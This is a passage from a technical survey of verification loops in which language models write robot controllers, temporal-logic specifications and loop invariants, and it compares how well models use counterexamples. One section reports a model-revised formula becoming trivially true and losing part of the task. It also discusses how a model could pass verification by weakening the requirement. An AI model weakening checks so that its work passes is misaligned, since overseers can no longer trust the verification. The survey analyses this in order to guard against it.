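The 2023 fine-tuning study by Yang and colleagues uses verification to train the language model. For each driving task, the language model writes several answers. A program converts each answer into a controller with GLM2FSA's rules, and a verifier counts how many of 15 traffic rules the controller satisfies. Any two answers to the same task can form a training pair, and the one whose controller satisfies more rules is preferred. Ten answers give up to 45 pairs.

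Training then uses direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The researchers trained Llama2-7B, an openly available language model with seven billion parameters, on about 3,000 pairs. To save memory, they kept each large weight matrix W fixed and trained a small correction AB that is added to it. If W has 4,000 rows and columns and AB has rank 8, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

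The share of rules satisfied rose from 60 percent to above 90 percent. For a right turn at a traffic light, the original controller checked for cars from the left and then, in a separate step, for pedestrians. The verifier found a run in which the light turned red and a car arrived during the second check. After training, the language model put both checks in one step, and the controller passed. A person had made almost the same repair in GLM2FSA's stop-sign task, but here the language model was trained only on which answers were better than others, without being given the counterexample.

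Rankings discard even more information than LAD-VF's loss does. A ranking shows that an answer satisfying 15 rules is better than another answer, but not whether the other satisfied 14 rules or two. A plan to stay parked would also rank well.

Fine-tuning had the highest test score in the LAD-VF comparison, 0.978, but it needed more training data and adapted less well to other robots. It scored 0.63 on an indoor delivery robot, where LAD-VF scored 0.88, and 0.75 on a robot arm, where LAD-VF scored 0.85. People rewrote the variables and rules for each new robot and kept the structure of the optimized prompt. The arm comparison covered only 20 tasks, and the researchers list a single rule for the arm, so the scores correspond to 15 and 17 passing plans.

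A team has to work with the prompt if it can't change the model's weights, and may still prefer to for a safety-critical system even if it can, because a reviewer can compare two prompts line by line but not two sets of weights.

### The next plan still needs a check

When NuSMV accepts a plan, the result covers every run of that plan in the environment model. The same prompt can produce a different plan each time, so each new plan needs its own check, even with a better prompt or fine-tuned weights.

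An average safety score doesn't show how many plans satisfy every rule. With 15 rules, a score of 0.950 means that the average plan breaks 0.75 rules. The share of plans that break at least one rule could then be anywhere from 5 percent, if each of those plans breaks all 15, to 75 percent, if each breaks only one. LAD-VF's score of 0.860 means an average of 2.1 broken rules per plan, so there may be no plan that satisfies every rule. An operator needs to know the share of plans that do, which the researchers don't report.

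A better prompt still saves work. If a quarter of the plans pass and the attempts are independent, the loop needs four attempts on average to find one that does. If 95 percent pass, it rarely needs a second. A verifier that rejects the failures makes both prompts equally safe with respect to the rules it checks, and the better prompt gets there sooner. (Those rules may themselves be too weak. One of LAD-VF's requires only that the robot stop at some point after seeing a pedestrian.)

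Verification can be insufficient even when the prompt contains the verified text. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of language models that work at the same time and share resources such as files or machines. One language model writes a protocol for sending messages and taking turns, and a model checker searches it for deadlocks and similar faults. If the check fails, the language model receives the full counterexample and repairs the protocol. All 48 protocols passed, 30 on the first attempt and the rest within four repairs. The program then copied each model's part of the verified protocol word for word into that model's prompt.

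In a comparison under the same runtime, verified protocols reduced the share of runs that got stuck from 31.1 to 14.1 percent. In the study's main test, 8.8 percent of runs under this runtime still ended in deadlock because participants didn't follow the order of steps in their prompts. LAD-VF avoids this problem because the robot executes the automaton that NuSMV checked. In TraceFix, a language model reads the verified steps and selects actions. A monitor blocks messages and resources that the protocol doesn't include, but doesn't enforce the order of the steps. Xia and colleagues propose having the monitor track each participant's place in the protocol so that it could also reject steps taken too early.

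## Revising the specification or the environment model

If the environment model allows events that can't happen, or the specification requires more than any controller can achieve, revising the controller or the prompt won't help. The loop then has to revise the model or the specification. A mistake in these revisions can make a bad controller pass verification, so they need more care than changes to the controller or the prompt.

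### Splitting a state that hides too much

Suppose a driverless shuttle is waiting at a red light. Its controller starts the shuttle as soon as the light is no longer red, and the shuttle then spends one step in the junction. The specification requires the shuttle to eventually cross and never to be in the junction while the light is red. The real light cycles from red to green to amber, and each colour lasts at least one step.

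To keep the environment model small, an engineer has merged green and amber into one state, "not red". The merged state has to allow whatever either colour allows, and since amber can turn red, so can "not red". The verifier returns this run:

| Step | Light in the merged model | Shuttle | Real light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | red | at the line | red |
| 1 | not red | at the line, sets off | green |
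| 2 | red | in the junction | green or amber |

A program can detect that the run is spurious by following it through the detailed model. Red is always directly preceded by amber and followed by green, so the light at step 1 would have to be both green and amber. The program splits "not red" into green and amber and runs the verifier again. The original controller now passes, because a light that has just turned green can't be red one step later.

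Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated this procedure in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. Their method builds a coarse initial model from the control structures of the program under test. It separates merged states only when a counterexample depends on the difference between them, which keeps the number of states small.

Merging states adds runs and never removes any, so a pass on the merged model also holds for the detailed one. The pass may not hold for a real light that behaves differently from the detailed model. If an approaching ambulance can switch the light straight from green to red, the run in the table can happen, and splitting the state has removed it from the model. A program can therefore split states on its own, but someone has to confirm that the detailed model describes the light correctly.

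### When the counterexample is a strategy

The shuttle's controller was fixed, so one run was enough to reject it. One run proves much less when the task is to find a controller, because another controller might have given a different order at step 1. *Counterexample-guided Control* (Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, 2003) extends abstraction refinement to this problem and treats it as a game between the controller and the system it controls. A counterexample in this game is a strategy with a reply to every order the controller might give.

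In the merged model, the environment's strategy is to turn the light red at the step after the shuttle sets off. The shuttle breaks the safety rule if it sets off and never gets across if it doesn't, so no controller can succeed.

In *Summary*, Dahrendorf (2008) explains that when the specification only forbids certain error states, the method represents such a strategy as a finite tree. The tree branches for every order available to the controller when it moves, but needs only one chosen reply when the environment moves. Every branch ends in an error state or a dead end. For requirements such as eventually getting across, the tree becomes a finite graph that can contain loops.

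When the method merges states, the controller may use only the moves available in all of them, while the environment may use any move available in at least one. A controller that wins under these rules also wins the detailed game.

To test a strategy, the program works back from the ends of the tree to its root. At each point it keeps only the detailed states from which the environment can force a violation. If no states remain at the root, the strategy is spurious, and the program splits the merged states accordingly. In the shuttle game, amber can turn red at the next step but green cannot. Once the two are separate, a controller that sets off on green wins.

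When the controller has no choices, the method reduces to ordinary refinement for verification. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012) applies the same idea to games with chance as well as an opponent.

### A door that may stay shut

Sometimes the environment's strategy is genuine. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to a room behind an automatic door that it can't open. It must never try to pass while the door is shut:

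G (pass → open) ∧ F delivered

The environment can defeat every controller by keeping the door shut at every step, whatever the robot does. This is a counterstrategy, a way for the environment to play that no controller can beat, and it shows that the specification is unrealizable. The engineer can make the task realizable by adding the assumption that the door opens again and again:

G F open → (G (pass → open) ∧ F delivered)

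A controller that drives to the door, waits, and goes through when it is open satisfies the new formula. This works only if the robot can see the door and pass through it within one step. If passing takes two steps, the environment can open the door and shut it once the robot starts through. The engineer would then also have to assume that the door never shuts while the robot is passing.

A program can derive such assumptions from the counterstrategy. Rajeev Alur, Salar Moarref and Ufuk Topcu give an algorithm in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*. (GR(1) is a restricted part of linear temporal logic for which a program can find controllers in polynomial time.) The algorithm treats the counterstrategy as a graph and looks for simple formulas that hold on every run through it. The negation of any such formula is an assumption that rules the counterstrategy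 out. For the door, the graph has a single state that loops back to itself, and the algorithm would produce three candidates (X means "at the next step"):

| True whenever the environment plays this way | Candidate assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| F G ¬open | G F open | The door opens again and again |
| F ¬open | G open | The door is never shut |
| F (¬open ∧ X ¬open) | G (¬open → X open) | The door is never shut for two steps in a row |

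The program discards any candidate assumption that contradicts the existing ones, because assumptions that cannot all hold make every specification trivially realizable. It then tests whether a controller exists under each remaining candidate. If none is enough, it computes a new counterstrategy and adds another assumption. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) describes the search as a tree in which each branch collects assumptions until they are sufficient or contradict each other.

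In an earlier method by Li, Dworkin and Seshia (2011), the user writes templates with blanks for the variables, and the program tries the possible ways to fill them. Alur and colleagues instead derive the assumption's form from the counterstrategy, although the user still chooses which variables it may contain.

One of their tests took the specification of a computer bus, the shared channel through which parts of a chip exchange data, and removed the assumption that the bus becomes ready again and again. The algorithm recovered this assumption from the first counterstrategy, which had five states. It also produced an alternative assumption, that one of the devices on the bus stops requesting access from the second step on. Either assumption makes the specification realizable, but the second does so by excluding later requests from a device that uses the bus.

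The other test was a lift that may move up only if somebody has pressed a button. The designer added a requirement that the lift visit every floor again and again, which it can't meet if nobody ever presses a button. The algorithm generated two alternative assumptions: that somebody presses a button again and again, or that somebody presses one after every step without a request. The first is more reasonable, as Alur and colleagues note. But the designer could also question the new requirement, since a lift has little reason to keep visiting every floor when nobody is in the building. The algorithm can't revise the requirement because it only adds assumptions.

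### Why a weaker assumption is better

All three assumptions about the door make the task realizable, but they allow different robot behavior. Under G open, the robot may drive into the doorway without looking, because the formula constrains it only in runs where the door is always open. If somebody shuts the door even once, the assumption fails and any behavior by the robot satisfies the formula.

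The assumption G F open gives much better protection. However long the door has been shut, it may still open later, so no finite run proves the assumption false. If the controller ever tried to pass through a shut door, the run could still go on to satisfy the assumption, and the formula would be violated. The controller therefore has to keep obeying the safety rule even if the door never opens again. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2016) likewise connects unnecessarily strong assumptions with less robust controllers.

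The weakest adequate assumption can be hard to identify. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) describe a system that must eventually grant every request but may not grant anything in the step after a cancel signal. This is impossible if the environment always sends "cancel". Assuming that it never cancels would solve the problem, but the resulting system could ignore the signal. It is enough to assume that every request is eventually followed by a step without a cancel signal. An even weaker assumption would allow the environment to keep cancelling once it has seen the grant. The researchers show that some specifications have no single weakest assumption, and that finding a minimal one can be computationally hard.

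They also require that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the controller does. In the door example, strengthening G F open to G F (open ∧ robot at door) violates this requirement, because the robot can make the assumption false by staying away from the door. The specification then holds even though the robot delivers no parcels. The environment can always satisfy G (robot at door → F open) by opening the door, and this assumption is weaker than G F open because the door may stay shut while the robot is elsewhere.

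### Repairing a robot after an assumption fails

An assumption can also turn out to be false while the robot is working. When this happens, *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption and uses a language model to propose new skills that let the robot finish the task without it.

In one of their examples, a robot carries a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. An empty cup may not enter the assembly area. The designer assumed that the cup can become full or empty only while it is on a table, but it becomes empty while the robot is carrying it to the assembly area. None of the robot's skills lets it turn back halfway. A new skill that returns the robot to the loading area solves the problem, because the robot can put the cup down there and wait for a refill.

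INPROVF first has a language model describe the workspace and the current controller in ordinary English, then propose skills in a fixed format that gives the conditions before, during and after each one. If a parser finds the format correct, a program relaxes the assumption to include the event that just happened, adds the new skills and checks whether the specification is realizable.

If it isn't, the program computes a counterstrategy and reduces it to a sentence or two. A state in which the robot has no permitted next move indicates a broken safety rule, and a solver identifies which one. A loop that the robot can't leave indicates a goal it will never reach. In the cup example, one message reported that a proposed skill broke the rule against driving into the region where a traffic cone stood. Another reported that the skills didn't allow an empty cup to reach the loading table.

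The tests covered 12 assumption failures in four workspaces: a factory, a larger version of it, an apartment where a robot does laundry, and an emergency room patrolled by a swarm of robots. They used OpenAI's o1-preview as the language model, with at most five rounds of feedback and three runs for each failure.

| Version | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| INPROVF | 35 of 36 |
| Without feedback from the formal analysis | 26 of 36 |
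| Without the English descriptions | 20 of 36 |

The version without feedback also prompted the language model repeatedly, so extra attempts alone don't explain the difference of nine runs. This comparison is therefore better than the before-and-after figures for the driving tasks, although it uses a small sample of 12 failures chosen by the researchers.

Meng and colleagues also compared INPROVF with their earlier method, which searches for new skills by modifying existing ones and uses no language model. In the small factory, the earlier method took 144 seconds on average and INPROVF took 92. In the three larger workspaces, the earlier method never finished within the 3,000-second limit. When they removed the limit for one failure, it ran for more than five hours before running out of memory.

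The 92 seconds don't include the time INPROVF spends writing the English descriptions, which it does once, before the robot starts work. This took about 82 seconds for the factory. If that time counts, the first repair in the small factory was slower than with the older method. The researchers warn that comparing times may be unfair, because the language model ran on GPUs with heavily optimized software and the older method ran on an ordinary processor. The older method's failure to finish in the larger workspaces is more important than the difference in times.

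A successful check means that a controller exists if the new skills work as described. Someone still has to determine whether the robot can perform them. A skill that moves the robot from one region to another may be impossible if the environment model leaves out a step between the regions.

### Revising a specification written by a language model

AutoSafeLTL, the system in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, checks a specification before any controller exists. A language model translates driving directions into a formula φ, and a program checks φ against a safety rule ψ that people wrote beforehand:

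L(φ) ⊆ L(ψ)

L(φ) is the set of all runs that satisfy the task φ, so the line means that every run the task allows also obeys the rule ψ. If the check fails, the counterexample is a run that satisfies φ but breaks ψ, and the system's two language models use it to revise φ.

Junle Li, Meiqi Tian and Bingzhuo Zhong tested the system on 50 sets of directions generated by a language model, with GPT-4 doing the translation and repair. Only one of the initial translations obeyed the rule. After an average of six rounds, the system produced 36 formulas, all of which passed the check.

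The researchers report this as a violation rate of 0 percent, but the system never outputs a formula that fails, so the rate would have been 0 however few formulas it produced. The other 14 sets of directions gave no formula within 25 rounds, either because the software crashed or because no formula could meet both the task and the rule. Without the language model that interprets the counterexample, only about 5 percent of the directions led to a formula. The result was about the same without the step that matches the task's vocabulary to the rule's.

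The check compares φ only with the rule, so it can't detect that a revision has lost part of the task. The paper's main example shows this happening. The directions begin by telling the driver to go straight for 200 metres, and the first formula requires this with F straight_200m. The final version contains

F straight_200m ∨ G ¬straight_200m

This is true of every run, because the car either goes straight for 200 metres at some point or never does, so it does not enforce the first instruction. The researchers found 88 percent agreement in meaning between the formulas and the directions, and they attribute some of the differences to safety adjustments.

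The printed example has another problem. A run in which the car never drives or turns can satisfy the final formula but breaks the printed rule, which in that case requires the car to be at its destination at every step. A correct check of these two formulas would have failed, so one of them is presumably misprinted.

A formula that no run can satisfy also passes the inclusion check trivially, whatever the rule, because the empty set is a subset of every set. A program should therefore check that φ is satisfiable before it accepts a pass. This wouldn't have preserved the 200 metres, because that required a comparison with the original directions.

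### Who may change the requirement

Weakening the requirement is usually the easiest way to make a controller pass. In logic, a new assumption A does this just as effectively as deleting part of the specification Φ:

A → Φ is equivalent to ¬A ∨ Φ

"Assuming the door keeps opening, deliver the parcel" and "deliver the parcel unless the door eventually stays shut for good" are the same formula, so the verifier treats them identically. Whether the change adds a reasonable assumption or abandons the delivery depends on whether the real door keeps opening.

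The methods above leave this decision to the user. Alur and colleagues have the user confirm that an assumption fits the intended design. *Mining Missing Assumptions from Counter-Examples* describes a similar process for circuits, where missing assumptions cause most of the false failures. A program generates several counterexamples to the same property, extracts the relevant behaviour and gives the user a few candidate assumptions to review. But the user may be the engineer whose controller has just failed, who has a strong reason to accept one of the assumptions.

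It would be safer to require different evidence, and a different person's approval, depending on what the change does:

| Change | Example | Evidence | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a misstatement | Replacing G (open → pass) with the intended G (pass → open) | Runs on which the two formulas disagree | The people responsible for the rule |
| Adding a true assumption | G F open | How the door works and who controls it | Whoever is responsible for the door |
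| Dropping a demand | The robot may leave the parcel outside | Proof that the demands conflict, and an account of who loses by the change | Whoever answers for the consequences, after consulting the people affected |

When a formula is suspected of misstating a rule, a program can search for runs that satisfy either that formula or its proposed replacement, but not both. In one such run, the door is open while the robot is still at the shelf, which the mistaken formula forbids. In another, the robot forces its way through a door that is always shut, which the mistaken formula allows. As with the warehouse robot, the people responsible for the rule should judge the runs before they see the new formula.

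An added assumption needs evidence from outside the verifier. The engineer can't prove G F open from a log of the door, because every log ends. The building manager might promise that the door opens at least every 15 minutes during working hours. This is a stronger claim, but the engineer can refute it from a log and the robot can monitor it. The engineer can verify the controller under G F open and have the robot call for help after 15 minutes. A door that stays shut wouldn't count as a violation under INPROVF's definition, which covers only single transitions that an assumption forbids, because one more step with the door shut doesn't contradict G F open.

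Dropping a demand is a decision about what people will accept. A counterstrategy can prove that the robot can't meet every demand under the current assumptions, but it can't determine which one to drop. The engineer could also make the robot's task realizable by deleting the rule about shut doors. If nobody with the authority to drop a demand agrees, the team has to change the equipment, for example by giving the robot a way to open the door.

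A language model can propose any of these changes, but it shouldn't be able to make them while it is trying to get a controller to pass. CIll has a similar rule. The program that runs the loop can enforce the restriction by giving the model write access only to the controller or the prompt.

The loop should also keep every counterexample reproduced on the real system and test each one against the revised specification. If the new specification allows a run that the old one forbade, the revision has weakened the requirement, even if it looks like a correction. If a reproduced run contradicts a new assumption, the assumption is false. For example, one recorded step with the door shut refutes the assumption G open.

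## Whether language models make use of counterexamples

As in the driving tasks, a loop that sends counterexamples to a language model also gives the model more attempts. If the model's second controller passes, the counterexample may have helped, or the model may have succeeded only because it had another attempt.

A control can separate these explanations. It sends the language model the original prompt, unchanged, as many times as the loop called the model, and the verifier checks every answer. This resampling uses no counterexamples, so only the loop's improvement over it is evidence that the model used the counterexamples it received. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into the answers, and the control needs it above zero because at zero the same prompt gives nearly the same answer each time.

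Most of the loops described so far had no such control. INPROVF came closest, because it also tested a version that retried without the formal feedback.

### Early doubts

Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) applied the control to graph colouring in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* and got a discouraging result. The task is to colour the points of a graph with a limited number of colours so that no two linked points share a colour. A counterexample is a single link whose ends have the same colour.

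GPT-4 coloured 16 of 100 graphs correctly at the first attempt. With up to 15 more attempts and a reliable verifier, it solved nearly 40. The results did not differ significantly whether the verifier told GPT-4 only that its answer was wrong, or also identified one link between two nodes of the same colour, or all such links. When GPT-4 instead gave 15 separate answers to the original prompt, with no feedback, the verifier found a correct one for 40 graphs. The researchers concluded that guessing repeatedly without feedback works as well as receiving carefully crafted feedback.

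Another of their experiments accidentally tested the effect of false feedback. GPT-4 checked its own colourings and wrote its own criticism, much of it about clashes that didn't exist. Only one final answer was correct, because GPT-4 kept rejecting good colourings. But in 40 of the 100 conversations it had produced a correct colouring at some point. So if a reliable verifier had decided when to stop, false criticism would have done as well as true criticism.

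Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to three more tasks. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Blocksworld asks for a plan to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the meaningful words replaced, so that an action might be "succumb" and its precondition "pain". The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved, with up to 15 rounds of feedback:

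| Task | One attempt | Pass/fail | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues call the differences between the kinds of feedback very small. That is true for three of the tasks but not for Blocksworld, where the model solved 27 more problems when told its first error than with pass/fail feedback, and 19 more than with 15 fresh attempts. With 100 problems, differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

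Blocksworld is also the task most like writing a controller. The verifier reports the first action that can't be carried out and the condition it lacks, which is close to a short counterexample. In Mystery Blocksworld the verifier reports the same kind of fault, but the benefit disappears, probably because GPT-4 could use the report only when the words were meaningful. If so, a run printed as p₀, p₁, p₃, p₅ may be nearly useless to a language model, while the same run with "light red" and "car coming" written out could help.

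Elsewhere the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. When two methods each solve about 40 of 100 problems, the standard error of their difference is roughly 7 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of 5 points.

The same number of attempts can also require different amounts of compute. In a conversation with feedback, each new prompt repeats the earlier answers. Over 15 attempts, the language model processes 0 + 1 + … + 14 = 105 old answers again, plus the comments on them, so 25 fresh attempts can easily use less compute than 15 with feedback. In every task except Blocksworld, 25 fresh attempts also solved the most problems.

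Fresh attempts still depend on the verifier. Taking the most common of 15 answers instead of checking them gave about the same results as a single attempt.

### Hints from a tutor who knows the answer

Two years later, with newer language models, the content of the feedback clearly mattered. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of Llama, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both with and without extended thinking, allowing up to ten attempts at each problem. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, science questions and long multiplication. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, to explain which step was wrong and how to proceed. A program masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation.

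For the Llama models, the researchers compared giving these explanations with telling the model only that its answer was wrong. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with explanations, 26.7 points more than without them. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it reached 96.5 percent with explanations, a gain of 10.6 points. Both versions allowed the same number of attempts and showed the model its earlier answers, so extra attempts can't explain the difference.

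This is better feedback than a verifier can normally give, because a verifier that rejects a controller has no correct one to compare it with and can't show how to get to one. The experiment is closer to tutoring, and its results set a generous upper limit on how much a counterexample might help.

Even with a tutor, the language models left a lot of feedback unused. Jiang and colleagues estimated how accurate each model would have been if it had acted on all of the feedback. On AIME, the best models were still 15 to 25 percent below that target after ten attempts, and most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. In multiple-choice tasks, the models often chose an option again after being told it was wrong. Rejecting repeated answers and raising the temperature helped, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

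### Counterexamples compared with random examples

*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, a 2026 study by Hongyi Liu and colleagues, provides some of the best evidence that language models benefit from counterexamples. The model has to infer a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings. For example, (a b + a c)* describes every string made by repeating "ab" and "ac" in any order. The model starts from a few strings labelled as inside or outside the set and proposes an expression. A program with access to the target expression then returns counterexamples, which are strings that only one of the two expressions describes.

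Liu and colleagues measured difficulty by how deeply the repetition signs are nested. For the hardest simple expressions, with four levels, they made 63 runs of each method using gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI language model:

| Method | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelled strings | 2 of 63 | 3.2% |
| Counterexamples | 15 of 63 | 23.8% |
| Counterexamples with reflection and repair | 24 of 63 | 38.1% |

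The language model first reflects by explaining what was wrong with its last expression, and during repair a program tests each new expression against all the stored strings and returns the strings that the expression gets wrong. On a second set of expressions, adapted from an existing collection and written in a richer syntax, the score for the hardest group rose from 38.9 percent with random strings to 68.5 percent with counterexamples and 74.1 percent with the full method.

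The baseline also receives new labelled strings, up to about 3,000, roughly the same limit as for the counterexample methods. The experiment therefore tests whether strings chosen to expose an error are more useful than strings chosen at random, and on these tasks they clearly are.

The methods didn't all get the same number of attempts, however. The counterexample methods had up to 12 rounds. The baseline's sample grew "logarithmically" from 3 strings to 3,000, which would mean about 11 attempts if it doubled each time but only 4 if it grew tenfold. Repair allowed up to three proposals per round, and the program checked each against the target, so the full method had up to 36 chances to be right. Some of the increase from 23.8 to 38.1 percent may come from these extra chances.

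Extra attempts are unlikely to explain all of the improvement from counterexamples. For most of the harder groups, counterexamples without reflection or repair succeeded more often than random strings while using fewer tokens in total. Liu and colleagues also tried a variant of repair in which the language model wrote ten expressions per round and a program kept the one that best fitted the stored strings. It solved 81.0, 61.9 and 61.9 percent of the expressions with one, two and three levels of nesting, compared with 85.7, 71.4 and 61.9 percent for one expression per round. But ten expressions written in a single answer aren't ten independent attempts, and each group had only 21 runs, so the difference between 81.0 and 85.7 percent is one expression. Both versions also received counterexamples, so the comparison tests different ways of using them.

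Removing repair lowered the success rates more than removing reflection did. With both, the rates were 100, 85.7 and 76.2 percent. Without reflection they were 95.2, 76.2 and 76.2 percent, and without repair they were 85.7, 66.7 and 66.7 percent, about the same as with counterexamples alone. The language model sometimes proposed expressions that contradicted examples in its own prompt, which is the kind of mistake that repair catches.

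The full method helped GPT-5.4 less than it helped gpt-oss-120b. On three-level expressions, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 75.0 percent from random strings and 85.7 percent with the full method, while gpt-oss-120b went from 19.0 to 76.2 percent. On four-level expressions, GPT-5.4 solved 85.7 percent with the full method, but the researchers report no result from random strings. The method may help GPT-5.4 more on harder expressions, but this experiment can't confirm that.

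Counterexamples may also be less useful when the task is to write a controller, because a verifier with only a specification can't report errors in both directions. The program in this study can because, like Angluin's teacher, it has access to the one correct answer.

That difference may also explain part of the disagreement with the graph-colouring study. A graph can have many correct colourings, so fresh attempts have a fair chance of finding one. A regular expression must match exactly one set of strings, and a fresh attempt is very unlikely to hit on a complicated set by luck. Controllers probably fall in between. Fresh attempts may be enough for a loose specification, but they are less likely to satisfy a long list of interacting rules.

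### Counterexamples compared with scores

Score-only feedback, which LAD-VF uses to improve prompts, measures how badly a candidate did but doesn't show where it failed. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) tested whether a language model does better when it is told where a candidate failed.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to write a heuristic, a program that estimates how far each state is from the goal. A simple controller can then choose any action that lowers the estimate, a method called hill climbing, but it gets stuck if no action does. The heuristic must therefore ensure that every non-goal state the controller can reach this way has an action that lowers the estimate.

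A checker follows these paths on a set of training tasks. When it finds a state where no action lowers the estimate, it stops and returns the state, the state's estimate and the estimate after every possible action.

In Blocksworld, for example, suppose block 1 is on block 2, block 3 is on block 4, and the goal is to swap blocks 1 and 3. An early heuristic estimated that this would take 4 actions, two for each misplaced block. Picking up either block raised the estimate to 5, because the heuristic detected only then that the other block was covering the destination. The final version detects at the start that the two blocks are in each other's way and estimates 6 actions, so picking up a block lowers the estimate to 5. This repair works for any ring of blocks in each other's way, so the language model had found a general rule.

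The researchers ran each method on 900 test tasks from ten planning domains, most of them much larger than the training tasks. Best-first search, unlike hill climbing, can go back and try another path when it gets stuck.

| How the heuristic was made | Solved by hill climbing | Solved by best-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Loop with counterexamples | 623.3 | – |
| Loop with scores | 412.3 | 572.7 |
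| Best of 25 fresh attempts | 430 | 573 |

(The figures for the two loops are averages over three runs.)

The loop with scores reported which training task had failed and how many states the search had examined. It did no better than 25 fresh attempts. The loop with counterexamples solved about 50 more tasks than either method, even though it wrote only 3.4 programs per domain on average. It also needed much less computation, because the checker abandons a bad program at its first failure. Evaluation took about 11 minutes per domain, compared with a published figure of 206 processor hours for the method with 25 attempts.

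This is a strong practical result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the counterexample. The other two methods selected heuristics for best-first search, so their low scores with hill climbing are unsurprising. Also, only the repair prompt gave Gemini the definition of the required property, so the second program was the first it wrote with that definition. The loop needed two programs or fewer on average in four of the ten domains, and there the definition may have been enough without the counterexample.

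A fairer control would put the definition in the original prompt, generate new programs and use the same checker to choose among them. It might do well in some domains, since the existing 25 attempts already produced a heuristic that solved all 90 Blocksworld tasks by hill climbing, while the counterexample loop averaged 77.3. The loop's largest gains were in domains such as Miconic, where the task is to control a lift. The loop solved all 90 tasks there, while the heuristic chosen from 25 attempts solved 7 by hill climbing and 83 by best-first search.

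### Grouped runs and faulty proofs

If a language model can use counterexamples, how the verifier presents them matters. Liu and colleagues grouped strings that fail in the same way. The program returns S[0-9]#run, which stands for all ten strings, instead of listing S2#run, S8#run and the others separately. With the full method, grouping raised the success rate on two-level simple expressions from 47.6 to 85.7 percent, and on three-level ones from 52.4 to 76.2 percent. The gains on the second set of expressions were smaller, from 76.2 to 81.0 percent and from 61.1 to 77.8 percent.

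Part of this benefit is probably that a grouped string carries the information of many ordinary ones. A grouped string also shows the language model which details don't matter, as removing the battery level would in the warehouse run.

Another option is to look for a mistake in the language model's reasoning. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents LORIS, a tool that does this for loop invariants, which are statements that hold before a program's loop starts and after each pass through it. A verifier can use a suitable invariant to prove what is true when the loop ends.

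In one of their examples, a program starts with a = 0 and j = 1. Each pass adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it, then adds 1 to j, and the loop ends when j exceeds m, a positive whole number. The goal is to prove that a finishes between −m and m. A language model proposed two main invariants:

−(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1

j ≥ 1

Both invariants are true, but they don't limit how large j can be. A counterexample to the final step of the proof would be m = 1, j = 5 and a = 4. These values satisfy both invariants and the loop has ended, but a is larger than m. The program can never reach this state, because with m = 1 the loop ends when j = 2. The language model would have to work out from these three numbers that the missing invariant is j ≤ m + 1.

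LORIS instead asks the language model to prove that its invariants are sufficient. A separate call to a language model translates each step of the proof into a logical implication, and a solver checks it. Here the proof wrongly inferred j = m + 1 from j > m. LORIS reported that step, and the next answer included the missing limit.

The researchers compared LORIS with LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, two tools that send counterexamples to the language model. They ran each tool five times on every program, with the same limits of 600 seconds and 150,000 tokens per run. These are the success rates with GPT-4.1:

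| Tool | 460 C programs | 50 programs with non-linear arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| LORIS | 93.1% | 83.2% |
| LaM4Inv | 84.6% | 38.8% |
| Clause2Inv | 84.9% | 76.0% |

The tools had equal limits, but LORIS used more tokens, about 11,000 per successful run on the main set compared with 5,100 for LaM4Inv and 2,800 for Clause2Inv. The tools also build their answers differently. LaM4Inv, for instance, combines valid parts of several failed answers. Because of these differences, the gap can't be attributed to the feedback alone. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the gap disappeared, as LORIS succeeded in 81.9 percent of runs and Clause2Inv in 82.6 percent.

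The results for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, suggest that feedback helped more than retrying alone would have. The model found a correct invariant at the first attempt in 700 of 2,300 runs, or 30 percent. LORIS then succeeded in 1,352 of the remaining 1,600, or 85 percent, and the problems it solved this way took an average of 1.19 rounds of feedback. Fresh attempts with a 30 percent chance of success would not fix so many failures so quickly.

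However, the first prompt also tells the language model not to explain its answer, while the feedback prompt asks it to analyse the problem before answering. Some of the improvement may come from this analysis, even for a language model that reasons before it answers. A control that asked for the same analysis without naming an error would show whether it does.

LORIS's feedback on a proof can report an error that the original doesn't contain, because some steps are translated incorrectly. The researchers checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 correct. LORIS also works better on small slips than on a basic misunderstanding. In one failed case, GPT-4.1 kept trying to repair its reasoning about negative values of a variable that could never become negative.

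The same approach could work for controllers. A language model asked to prove that the warehouse robot never meets a person might claim that the crossing is empty when the robot arrives because it was empty when the robot set off. The printed run shows a person walking in at that moment, but the faulty step in the proof also shows what the controller wrongly assumed.

### Running the control on one's own tasks

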